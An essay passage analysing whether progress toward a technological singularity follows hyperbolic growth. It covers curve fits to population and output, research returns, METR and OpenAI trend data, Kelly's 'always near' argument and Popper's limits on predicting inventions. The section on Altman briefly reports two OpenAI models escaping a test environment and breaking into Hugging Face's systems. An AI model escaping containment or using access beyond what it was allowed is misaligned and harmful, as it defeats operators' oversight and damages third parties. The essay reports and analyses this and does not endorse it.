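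Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. The regions' levels of technology did follow their order of size, with the Old World the most advanced, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides population, but this evidence does not depend on the shape of a curve.

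In the last step of Kremer's loop, more output leads to more people. This stopped holding in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Kremer's full model includes this effect and so predicts a slowdown at high incomes.

AI could replace the broken link between output and the number of researchers, because companies can spend output on more computers and run AI researchers on them. If it does, population history is relevant again, but only as evidence of what such a feedback loop can do while it is intact. We can't use that history to determine whether the new loop is strong enough.

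### Later fits and their dates

Several authors have fitted similar curves since 1960, to different quantities and by different methods.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*, fitted power laws with added oscillations that quicken as the limit date approaches. They found population and economic output both compatible with a limit date of 2052 ± 10. They knew that population growth had peaked in about 1970, and interpreted this as the singularity being rounded off. The peak came roughly eighty years before the limit date, a gap of only about 4% of the two thousand years their data cover. Their interpretation may be right, but it also means that the strongest evidence against the date no longer counts against it.

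David Roodman (2020), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the growth equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. This gives a probability distribution over futures instead of a single curve. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and thought the history showed an unstable system that might also collapse. He also compared each observation with what the model predicted from earlier ones. Growth in the industrial revolution was faster than predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

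In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen extrapolates a hyperbolic model of innovation and reaches a date of about 2040. He interprets this date as the transition to a "global brain", a web so well connected that it works as one mind.

The most varied set of fits comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They start from the idea that new things arise by combining existing ones. If M milestones can combine in every possible way, the number of combinations grows exponentially with M, and the equation is

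dM/dt = νe^(βM),

where ν and β are constants. The rate at which milestones arrive then follows a hyperbola, while their number grows only as a logarithm of the time left, though it too becomes infinite at the limit date. For population, only pairs matter, which gives back the familiar N².

| Fit | Quantity | Limit date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
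| Johansen and Sornette | World population and output | 2052 ± 10 |
| Heylighen | Innovation | about 2040 |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 milestones since the origin of the Milky Way | 2058 ± 18 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 20 transitions in life and society | 2016 ± 3 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
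| Bellina and colleagues | World output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |

Most of these dates fall around the middle of this century, but the population and output fits are not fully independent. They share much of their evidence, because estimates of world output before modern times are largely estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income. The dates also depend heavily on method. Earlier analysts fitted the two lists of milestones and got limit dates of 2029 and 2027. Bellina and colleagues used a different technique, which moved the first date 29 years later and the second 11 years earlier, into the past.

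Bellina and colleagues warn that a reliable limit date is almost impossible to estimate, because the errors are large and the result depends on where the data end. They also warn that a limit date can fall near a major event by coincidence. An earlier fit to output per person gave a limit date of 2005, close enough to the 2008 financial crisis to look like a successful prediction.

Their warning applies especially to the two dates with the smallest errors. The population fit forces the curve through the figure for 2020, and its error of 0.6 years covers only statistical uncertainty, assuming that the hyperbola is the right curve. That curve implies 4.0 billion people in 1960, when there were 3.0 billion, and about 1.75 billion in 1800, when there were about 1 billion. It also predicts that the population would grow by about 120 million in the year after 2020, but actual growth averaged 75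 million a year from 2020 to 2023. The output fit starts from a 2018 figure of 3.4 million billion dollars, about thirty times the size of the world economy. The incomes per head of 169 countries add up to about 3.4 million dollars, so the figure may be that sum with the wrong unit, and the series may not measure world output at all.

The lists of milestones have a different weakness. The first list contains about three events for every tenfold step back in time, from the internet, five years before 2020, to the first stars, ten billion years before 2020. Any list spread evenly in this way produces a hyperbola whose limit date is close to the date of the list. Someone in any century who remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones would compile such a list. A scholar in 1500 could have put the printing press and the voyages of discovery near the end and concluded that history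 was converging on the sixteenth century.

Bellina and colleagues argue that real systems advance in discrete steps, which have no singularity. They use a step-by-step version of their model to predict milestones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of the limit date of 2058. But the gaps between their milestones are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the gaps keep shrinking at this rate forever, they add up to a finite total, and the milestones converge on about 2103. Discrete steps remove a limit date only if the steps do not shorten too quickly, as Ord's theorem requires.

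Their fourth case, patents, has no limit date. The number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, while the number of technological categories that inventors combine grew roughly linearly until 1980. Innovation can therefore work by combining existing ingredients without accelerating towards a limit date, if those ingredients accumulate slowly enough.

The long history of output also fits curves without a limit date. In an abstract posted in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes world output over two million years as a combination of three exponential modes, "hunting", "farming" and "industry". If we count the slow growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, each was over a hundred times faster than the one before. On this account, growth has been steady except for a few abrupt changes of speed. *Is a singularity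 just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) suggests that historical trends point to another switch to much faster growth in roughly a century and a half.

A sequence of growth modes could still converge on a limit date. If every mode grew a hundred times faster than the last and ran for the same number of doublings, a mode of 10,000 years would lead to one of 100 years, then one of a year, and infinitely many modes would take only about 10,101 years in total. We can't tell from three or four modes whether the sequence continues.

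### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what we should already see in economic statistics if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit, rather than fitting a curve to the past. He considered two routes to such acceleration.

The first depends on demand. Computing improves much faster than haircuts or housing. If people spent an ever larger share of their money on the products of fast-improving industries, the whole economy's growth rate would approach that of those industries. That requires purchases to rise enough to more than offset falling prices. If the price of computing halves and people buy only 50% more of it, they spend 25% less on it. Nordhaus found that spending has generally not shifted towards the industries with the fastest productivity growth, so the slow industries still hold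 back average growth.

The second route is through supply. If machines can replace workers easily enough, a shortage of labour hardly limits what additional machines can produce. Output then depends increasingly on capital, which the economy can produce for itself, and growth speeds up. Before this happens, capital's share of income should rise, and so should the share of capital made up of computers and software. Productivity, investment and wages should also accelerate.

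Nordhaus found the first two signs but not the accelerations. He extrapolated the favourable trends, which put the singularity about a century or more away, and concluded that it was not near.

These tests have an advantage over the long-run fits because they check for a specific mechanism and could have come out positive. But their data come from before companies had AI systems that could do much of a programmer's work. They would also be slow to detect an explosion confined to AI research, because a few companies might improve their systems very quickly for a year before national statistics on wages or productivity showed anything unusual.

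### Whether research pays back enough

The AI feedback loop has a limit date in Jones's model only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured that difficulty by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for their pay. This ratio, called research productivity, fell in field after field. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

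The figures for chips support the idea of an intelligence explosion, although people often cite this finding as evidence against one. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, and over roughly the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of the result. If chips could do the research, and researchers' output rose in proportion to the number of transistors, each round of progress would supply far more labour than the next round needed. For the whole economy, each doubling of research effort produced only about a third of a doubling of productivity, so the same loop would weaken with each round.

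The ratio of doublings gained to doublings spent is thus more informative than the fact that ideas get harder to find. This ratio corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation, and the threshold is 1. Even the high figure for chips needs a serious qualification, because new chips need new factories. Returns above the threshold do not lead to a limit date if the generation time cannot fall far enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond human intelligence. He thinks this claim needs strong evidence because growth of that kind is so unusual, and he gives several reasons to expect the acceleration to fail:

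- Good ideas become harder to find, so a constant stream of them takes ever more effort.
- Any part of the process that resists improvement becomes a bottleneck. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of research instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster.
- Computing needs physical resources such as energy and materials, and these cannot keep growing at an accelerating rate.
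- Exponential increases in computing power have often bought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess.

The argument from chess is the weakest of these. Chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, so a limit date on one scale is also a limit date on the other. Ratings have so far risen in a straight line, which is evidence against a limit date whichever scale is used. The argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because it does not depend on how anyone measures intelligence and holds even if returns to research are high. Experiments, training runs and factories are plausible bottlenecks, and they also set a minimum generation time.

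Thorstad's reasons count mainly against lasting acceleration. They don't rule out a short burst, and recent estimates for AI suggest one is quite possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) modelled a world in which AI does all the work of improving AI software while the stock of computers stays fixed. Their central estimate was that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. That estimate is just above the threshold, and the range extends well below and above it.

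They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Their model includes an upper limit on efficiency, so these estimates describe a large but finite surge. The estimated returns to research come from years when human researchers did nearly all the work and computing power for experiments was growing quickly. If experiments matter more than the historical data suggest, researchers with a fixed stock of computers would make less progress.

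Davidson returned to the question in 2026 with Basil Halperin and others, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Ord uses this work as an example of the economists' approach, which assumes that AI can do research as well as people and treats improvement as continuous. In such continuous equations, a return of 1.2 is enough to produce a limit date, but if improvement happens in rounds of fixed length, the same return produces at most very rapid growth.

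### The newest data on AI

Some direct measures of AI progress show acceleration, but not all do. The longest-running is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR's first analysis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 the doubling time was closer to four months.

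Ord describes the growth as exponential or perhaps super-exponential. A single drop in the doubling time is as consistent with two exponentials joined together as with a hyperbola. Data that would distinguish them is also getting harder to collect, because the curves would separate at longer time horizons, where the measurements become unreliable. Ord notes that METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and that METR says its current version can't estimate horizons longer than that.

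The loss of language models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, has changed more dramatically. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records the loss of its base models on the company's own code. METR (2026) used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. We would have expected progress to slow, because under the usual scaling laws each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

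This is the strongest recent evidence of acceleration, and it comes from a quantity that had years of earlier data for comparison. However, it compares a period of less than a year with one of four years, and covers only one company's models and one kind of text. A large discovery, or several at once, could also produce a faster stretch without any feedback from AI to AI research. Loss also cannot become infinite. It falls towards a minimum set by how unpredictable the text is, so the trend in loss must eventually flatten even if the models keep improving in other ways.

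Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI by then wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by the news site Decrypt, reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and a larger organizational effort.

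In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The two statements could both be true, though they may seem to contradict each other. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace only because the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Similarly, AI labour might contribute a great deal to AI research but only keep progress on its old trend. To know whether recursive self-improvement is accelerating progress, we would need to know how much slower progress would have been without it, and neither statement includes that figure.

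### Why a finite record can't settle it

Even perfect measurements of these trends would leave the limit date open. For example, two quantities can both start at 1, with growth rates that start at 10% a year and double in the first five years. The first follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), where t is time in years, and becomes infinite at year 10. The second has no limit date because its growth rate rises only exponentially.

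| Year | Hyperbola | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 10 | infinite | 8.7 |

For the first five years, the two curves stay within 3% of each other. The typical error in von Foerster's fit was more than twice that, and estimates of AI capability are surely no more precise. An observer with such data, halfway to the supposed limit date, could not tell whether the limit was real. The curves separate later, but even then a third curve could follow the hyperbola to year 9 and then level off.

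This is why Ord says that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, we can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion from local measurements. Still, if each gain in capability produces a more than proportional increase in the speed of progress, we should be somewhat more confident in a limit date, and less confident if the increase is less than proportional. Ord also recommends watching whether this relationship is strengthening, and how far and how fast generation times can fall. Evidence about generation times is more useful, because a physical reason why a training run can't take less than a week bears directly on what happens later, unlike a well-fitting curve.

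### Choosing the quantity that is about to peak

The choice of quantity can mislead observers even before they fit a curve to it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which Hanson invited comments in 1998, the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko noted that as growth in one quantity slowed, futurists turned to another. They first watched population, which for some time followed a hyperbola. When it slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, expansion into space. By 1998 they had turned to computer memory and speed.

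Chislenko thought this was natural, because the quantities that attract the most attention at any time are the ones "just about to peak". Each time, all of history seems to have been leading up to the rapid growth of the current favourite, and people forget that they recently felt the same about another. He compared simple projections to working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

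Processor clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s, and chip designers turned to running many processors side by side. Attention has since moved to the computing power used in training, to time horizons, and now to pretraining loss.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Each quantity may have followed a separate S-curve, and the impression of general acceleration came from always looking at the steepest one. Or something broader may have been accelerating all along, and each quantity measured it for a while before reaching its own limit. Kurzweil prefers the second explanation, in which a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. The sequence of favourite quantities isn't evidence for one over the other, because under both explanations each favourite would slow down and another would replace it.

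A fairer test would choose the measures in advance and count those that fail to accelerate as well as those that do. It would include METR's time horizon and OpenAI's loss alongside DeepMind's steady index, the exponential growth of patents and the productivity figures that Nordhaus examined. Across these measures, acceleration in AI is real but uneven, and none shows progress converging on a particular date.

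## The claim that the limit is always ahead and never reached

Each quantity that futurists have favoured seemed at the time to be about to shoot upwards. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks every generation is bound to have this impression, and that the singularity will always seem about to happen but never come. He made this argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium, and posted it again in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity.

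### Why an exponential always seems about to take off

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and steep at the right-hand edge. The steep part appears wherever the chart ends, so it does not mark a special period. Philip Winston showed this in a set of charts that Kelly added to the essay. In the first, the curve is almost vertical at year 30. When Winston extends it by ten years, the part that looked vertical lies nearly flat, and the curve is almost vertical at year 40 instead. If the quantity doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in the extra decade, so the old peak shrinks to about 3% of the new chart's height.

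The algebra takes one line. If A(t) = A₀e^(kt), then for any delay s,

A(t + s) = e^(ks) × A(t).

If progress is exponential, waiting a given number of years multiplies the whole curve by a constant, and rescaling the chart so that today's value fills the page cancels that constant. Charts drawn in 1900, 2000 and 2100 would therefore have the same shape. With a doubling every two years, observers at any date find that half of the present level arrived in the last two years, and they expect 32 times as much in a decade.

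Kelly is right up to this point, and his argument counts against using the steepness of an exponential curve to date the singularity.

### What a hyperbola changes

Acceleration can also be hyperbolic rather than exponential. On the hyperbola A = C/(t* − t), where t* is the limit date, the percentage growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which rises as t* approaches. Observers can find the time left by dividing 1 by the growth rate. Growth of 10% a year means ten years left, and growth of 100% a year means one. Later observers find less time left, but they all calculate the same t*.

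The table gives the limit date that observers would calculate with this rule on three curves, all of which start by growing at 10% a year. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every five years.

| Year of observation | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 19 | 11.9 | 10 |

The supposed limit always stays ten years ahead on the exponential curve, as Kelly says, while its date is fixed on the hyperbolic one. The double exponential gives the same date as the hyperbola at year 5 but a later one at year 9, so a projected date that stays the same for a while is only weak evidence of a limit. A date that moves a year later every year is fair evidence that no limit is near.

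A member of a mailing list told Dan Clemmensen that the singularity would recede as he got closer to it. Clemmensen replied in a January 1999 post, *Re: Major Technologies*, that this was true for an exponential model, but not for a hyperbolic or a discontinuous one. He thought the discontinuous model was the most valid.

A hyperbola looks the same from every point in one respect, because the quantity always doubles in half the time left before the limit. Observers who measured time in units of the time left would all draw the same chart. But that unit shrinks towards zero, while a day stays the same length.

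### Kelly's remark about log-log charts

Kelly supports the argument with "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book that plots major events in the history of life and technology, which fall on a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the chart seemed to put the singularity at the present moment. Kelly infers that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly adds that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at time zero, "that is, now".

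This remark is wrong. On a log-log chart, each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Exponential growth is a straight line only on a chart whose vertical axis alone is logarithmic. The straight lines on a log-log chart are power functions, such as the hyperbola y = k/x. It is also false that every function shoots up at time zero. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so if it measures years before the present, the present lies infinitely far along it. But an exponential plotted against that axis levels off at its present, finite value.

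According to *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the straight line in Kurzweil's chart therefore means that the events follow a hyperbola, which Kurzweil overlooked. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) fitted the rate of events as 2.054/x^1.003 a year, where x is the number of years before 2029. If this were a law of history, Franklin's chart would have looked different from Kurzweil's. In 1800, 229 years before the limit date, the formula gives about one event every 113 years, which is too slow to have suggested a singularity in 1800.

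Franklin could have got that date only from a new list of milestones weighted towards his own recent past. Any such list may have this bias, so Kelly is right to distrust the chart, but the bias has nothing to do with the shape of an exponential.

### Whether people can recognize a transition from inside it

Kelly considers it most important that nobody can perceive such a transition while it is happening. In a story he tells, a caveman announces that everyone around the fire is talking, and the others don't understand him. Language changed the rules of human life, but the people acquiring it would have noticed only small steps. The investor Esther Dyson compared this to waking up, because people who are dreaming don't know they could wake.

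This argument doesn't depend on any curve, and it allows for the transition to come. Kelly expects a real one. When he reposted the essay, a reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules, not in the rate of change. Kelly agreed, admitted he had conflated the two, and wrote that "we could have a phase transition any day now". The claim that the singularity never arrives therefore applies only to the limit view, not the event view, and only if growth is exponential.

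People also seem able to recognize a transition while they are inside it, not only afterwards, if they have decided beforehand what to measure. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, knew within minutes that they had a self-sustaining chain reaction. Unlike the first speakers, they had worked out the threshold in advance, which was that each fission had to cause at least one more on average, and they had instruments to measure it.

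### A horizon that recedes as minds improve

Michael Lorrey gave a different reason for thinking the singularity unreachable in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, a 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, where many members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. He proposed that the singularity is the horizon of a person's vision of the future, not a destination. Progress towards it makes minds more capable and lets them see further, so the horizon moves away. At every stage, observers think of themselves as human and whatever lies above them as superhuman. Lorrey concluded that the singularity "will NEVER be reached".

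In the comments that Hanson collected that year, Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and has an "ever-elusive position". He thought most people had already reached their own horizon, because they had no useful model of how the society around them was changing.

Another member, den Otter, replied to Lorrey that if the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed time, such as thirty years from now. Den Otter was taking the event view and Lorrey was describing a prediction horizon, so they were not really contradicting each other. The first superintelligence could start running on a particular day, and everyone able to keep up with it would still have a limit to how far ahead they could predict.

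A horizon can also keep receding when there is a limit date. Suppose successive doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, ... years, and observers can always foresee the next three. Their horizon is at year 3.5 at the start, year 3.75 after the first doubling, and year 3.875 after the second. It recedes every time, as Lorrey says, but it never gets past year 4. If every doubling took two years, the same observers would have horizons at years 6, 8, 10 and so on without end.

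Vinge agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity". One reason was the probable size of the change, which he compared to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Human minds were flexible enough to absorb earlier technological changes, and "horizon" makes the next one sound like those.

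Vinge also objected that "horizon" suggests a traveller who remains the same person. One might call a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, but he thought the change from embryo to child was too large for the metaphor. He also expected the idea of a lasting self to become strange in distributed computer systems if some of their processes were as powerful as a human mind. He granted, however, that "horizon" has the advantage of implying ongoing change.

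Chislenko's answer to this difficulty was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of oneself as a process. There is then always someone for whom the limit is still ahead. But the limit is "always in the future" only for observers who keep up with the minds they are trying to foresee. Chislenko's answer is little help to people who stay as they are, because their ability to see ahead doesn't grow while those minds keep improving.

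### Two clocks

The speed explosion, with doublings that take 2, 1, 1/2, ... years, is an exact example of a limit that is always ahead and never reached from the designers' point of view. The designers speed up with the computers they run on, so every doubling feels like two years to them.

| Doublings completed | Outside clock | Inside clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years |
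| 3 | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1.4 days before the end of year 4 | 20 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes before the end of year 4 | 40 years |
| 30 | 0.12 seconds before the end of year 4 | 60 years |

Outsiders see the doublings converge on the end of year 4. The insiders live through endless, steady growth and never get there, so Kelly's argument is correct on their clock. The growth equation shows why. Suppose dA/dt = kA², and A is also the speed at which the insiders live. A short outside time dt then lasts ds = A dt for them. Dividing the first equation by A gives

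dA/ds = kA,

which is exponential growth. The same process is a hyperbola on one clock and an exponential on the other.

Brent Allsop argued in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001) that if we can't progress faster than we can comprehend, the future will always look like more of the same and things will never get out of our control, which he found reassuring. He may be right about people whose minds speed up with the machines, but anyone with an ordinary brain would reach the limit after four years of ordinary time.

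Even insiders have a limit date if the exponent r is above 2. The inside equation is dA/ds = kA^(r−1), and for such r, A goes to infinity at a finite inside time. This could happen if the minds became better as well as faster, so that each year of their own work yielded a larger percentage gain than the last. With r = 3, k = 1/4 and A starting at 1, the limit date is year 2 on the outside clock and year 4 on the inside clock.

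A minimum generation time has the opposite effect. If no doubling can take less than one outside day, then once the computers run 1,024 times faster than at the start, the next doubling takes 2.8 inside years, the one after it 5.6, and the one after that 11.2. Outsiders see speed double every day, while insiders see it rise by the same amount in each of their years, so progress would feel slower and slower to the fastest minds. This seems the most realistic of the three cases, because factories and physical experiments take outside time.

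### What insiders and outsiders would observe

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time and asked who would notice one. He imagined a society of software minds (the insiders) and ordinary humans who watch it from outside.

If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, nothing changes for them within their world. If they can see out, the outside world appears to slow down and, under hyperbolic growth, eventually to stop. Hutter points out that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole, where the traveller reaches the singularity in a finite time on their own clock but a distant observer never sees them cross the horizon. If the extra power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, no individual speeds up, though the larger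 society may produce more inventions per outside year.

The outsiders' view depends on where the computing power comes from. In an "inward explosion", a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Outsiders can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind, and eventually their recording equipment can't keep up. Hutter also argues from information theory that the whole society may come to look like noise from outside, because the insiders have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. In an "outward explosion", more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. Outsiders must compete with superior minds for resources, and they can flee only until the computers expand too fast for anyone to escape.

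Outsiders would not see intelligence become infinite in either case, and individual insiders would not experience it either. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody experiences it. He leaves the question open but distinguishes intelligence from speed. If two programs give the same answers and one is faster, the faster one is not obviously more intelligent.

The speed explosion, however, would be easy to detect. Outsiders who understood none of the insiders' thoughts could still measure the power the computers use and the time between generations of machines. Hutter expects they could monitor some coarse statistical properties after everything else had become unintelligible. Insiders could compare their own clock with one outside. Only an increase in intelligence, as distinct from speed, might go unnoticed by both groups.

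### Whether anyone can be "in" the singularity

Sam Altman has placed humanity at different points relative to the singularity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026, days after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that humanity was now in the singularity, adding, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On another podcast, released on 6 December 2026, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

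The first and last of these statements are compatible, because a traveller crosses a black hole's event horizon before reaching the singularity. The July remark doesn't fit with the December one unless the word changed meaning in between. Other industry leaders also disagree about where we are relative to the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying we are in the singularity and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying we are in its "foothills".

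Altman shares Kelly's main observation, writing in his essay that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. Kelly concludes from this that the singularity is meaningless, while Altman concludes that it happens "bit by bit", as people get used to one wonder after another. If the curve is exponential, Kelly's conclusion follows more naturally, because no stretch of the curve differs from the rest.

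On the limit view, nobody can be in the singularity, because every quantity is finite before the limit date t* and the model gives no value at t*. Altman's remark could mean that a process with a limit date is under way, but in Kremer's model of population that was already true a million years ago. It could also mean that the limit date is near. We could test that if Altman gave a date or showed that each generation of AI was taking less time than the last, with no sign of a minimum, but his statements include neither.

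If the singularity is an event, the remark can be tested once someone names that event. Critics have named different ones. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The Hugging Face models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) name two conditions for the singularity, that machines repeatedly improve themselves and that they exceed human intelligence, and argue that today's systems meet neither. A language model's internal settings are fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. On the second condition, they argue that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank on a single scale.

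The first argument uses the wrong test, because recursive self-improvement requires only that a model help build a better successor, not that it rewrite itself while it runs. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start and direct every round of training. Axios likewise reported in August 2026 that humans were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computing infrastructure. The second argument doesn't show that Altman is wrong, because if there is no common scale, both the claim that machines have overtaken people and its denial are undefined.

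Without an agreed threshold, people can date the singularity to almost any period. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* puts it in the late 1700s, when economic growth became exponential and everyone alive lived through the change without finding it strange. Altman's July remark does not rule out that date.

Altman's essay does contain claims that we can check. He predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". By August, according to Axios, OpenAI was saying that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If the company was right, this prediction came true. Altman also wrote that AI might make it possible to do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. This would be a better criterion than "singularity"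 if someone defined in advance how to measure a decade's worth of research.

The statement about the event horizon is harder to test, because it concerns what people could still prevent. Hutter noted that a singularity might already be unavoidable, and that whether we have passed the point of no return depends partly on how much freedom of choice we think a society has. In the December interview, Altman called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, so that people can still understand the future and predict it well. Such limits would be pointless if we had already passed the point of no return. He doesn't expect to need them forever, "because I think people will get smarter", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Lorrey also hoped for this in 1998, but he expected people to keep up without limits on the machines.

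## Whether a complete description of future progress would already be that progress

Altman wants AI to improve slowly enough that people can keep predicting the future well. One kind of prediction may be impossible however slowly AI improves, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Philosophers developed this argument for history and social science, but it also applies to the limit view. It suggests that nobody could describe every advance on the way to the singularity without already having made those advances.

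### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper aimed the argument at what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. He had Marxism in mind above all. The blog post *The futility of technology forecasting* (2008) lists the five steps that he gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
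2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself because, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had a clear idea of the internet in 1957, including how it would work, would have been its inventor. Popper also offered a formal proof about machines that try to predict their own results.

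Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. If the term means what people will know later but don't know now, then of course nobody knows any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is a truism, and it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

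The objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument only to a limited extent. He needs the further premise that people will discover things nobody can work out today, and the history of science supports that premise well enough. Without it, his argument leaves prediction possible, but still shows that if someone can state and justify today what scientists would otherwise have learned tomorrow, that part of the growth of knowledge happens today.

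The third step is weaker than the second. Mises Wire points out that we might foresee some important developments, such as the end of capitalism, even if we can't foresee them all. The Adam Smith Institute's post *Future Inventions* adds that people's aims steer their research and so give some guide to what they will find. The post lists inventions its author would like to see, such as trees that mature in a few years and a low-energy desalinator. It describes what each invention would do but not how it would work, and the author admits that nobody knows whether any of them is possible.

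### MacIntyre's wheel and Rescher's distinction

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's argument and gave its best-known example. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and by doing so invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that we cannot predict any invention that consists in a radically new concept, because we would need the concept to state the prediction.

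Popper's argument is about knowledge, so it applies only to predictions that someone has good reason to believe, while MacIntyre's is about meaning and applies even to guesses. The Stone Age speaker who explains what a wheel is has already invented it, even without evidence that anyone will build one, and even if nobody ever does.

The example also shows two limits of the argument. The speaker could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. And even after the speaker has explained the wheel, someone still has to build one.

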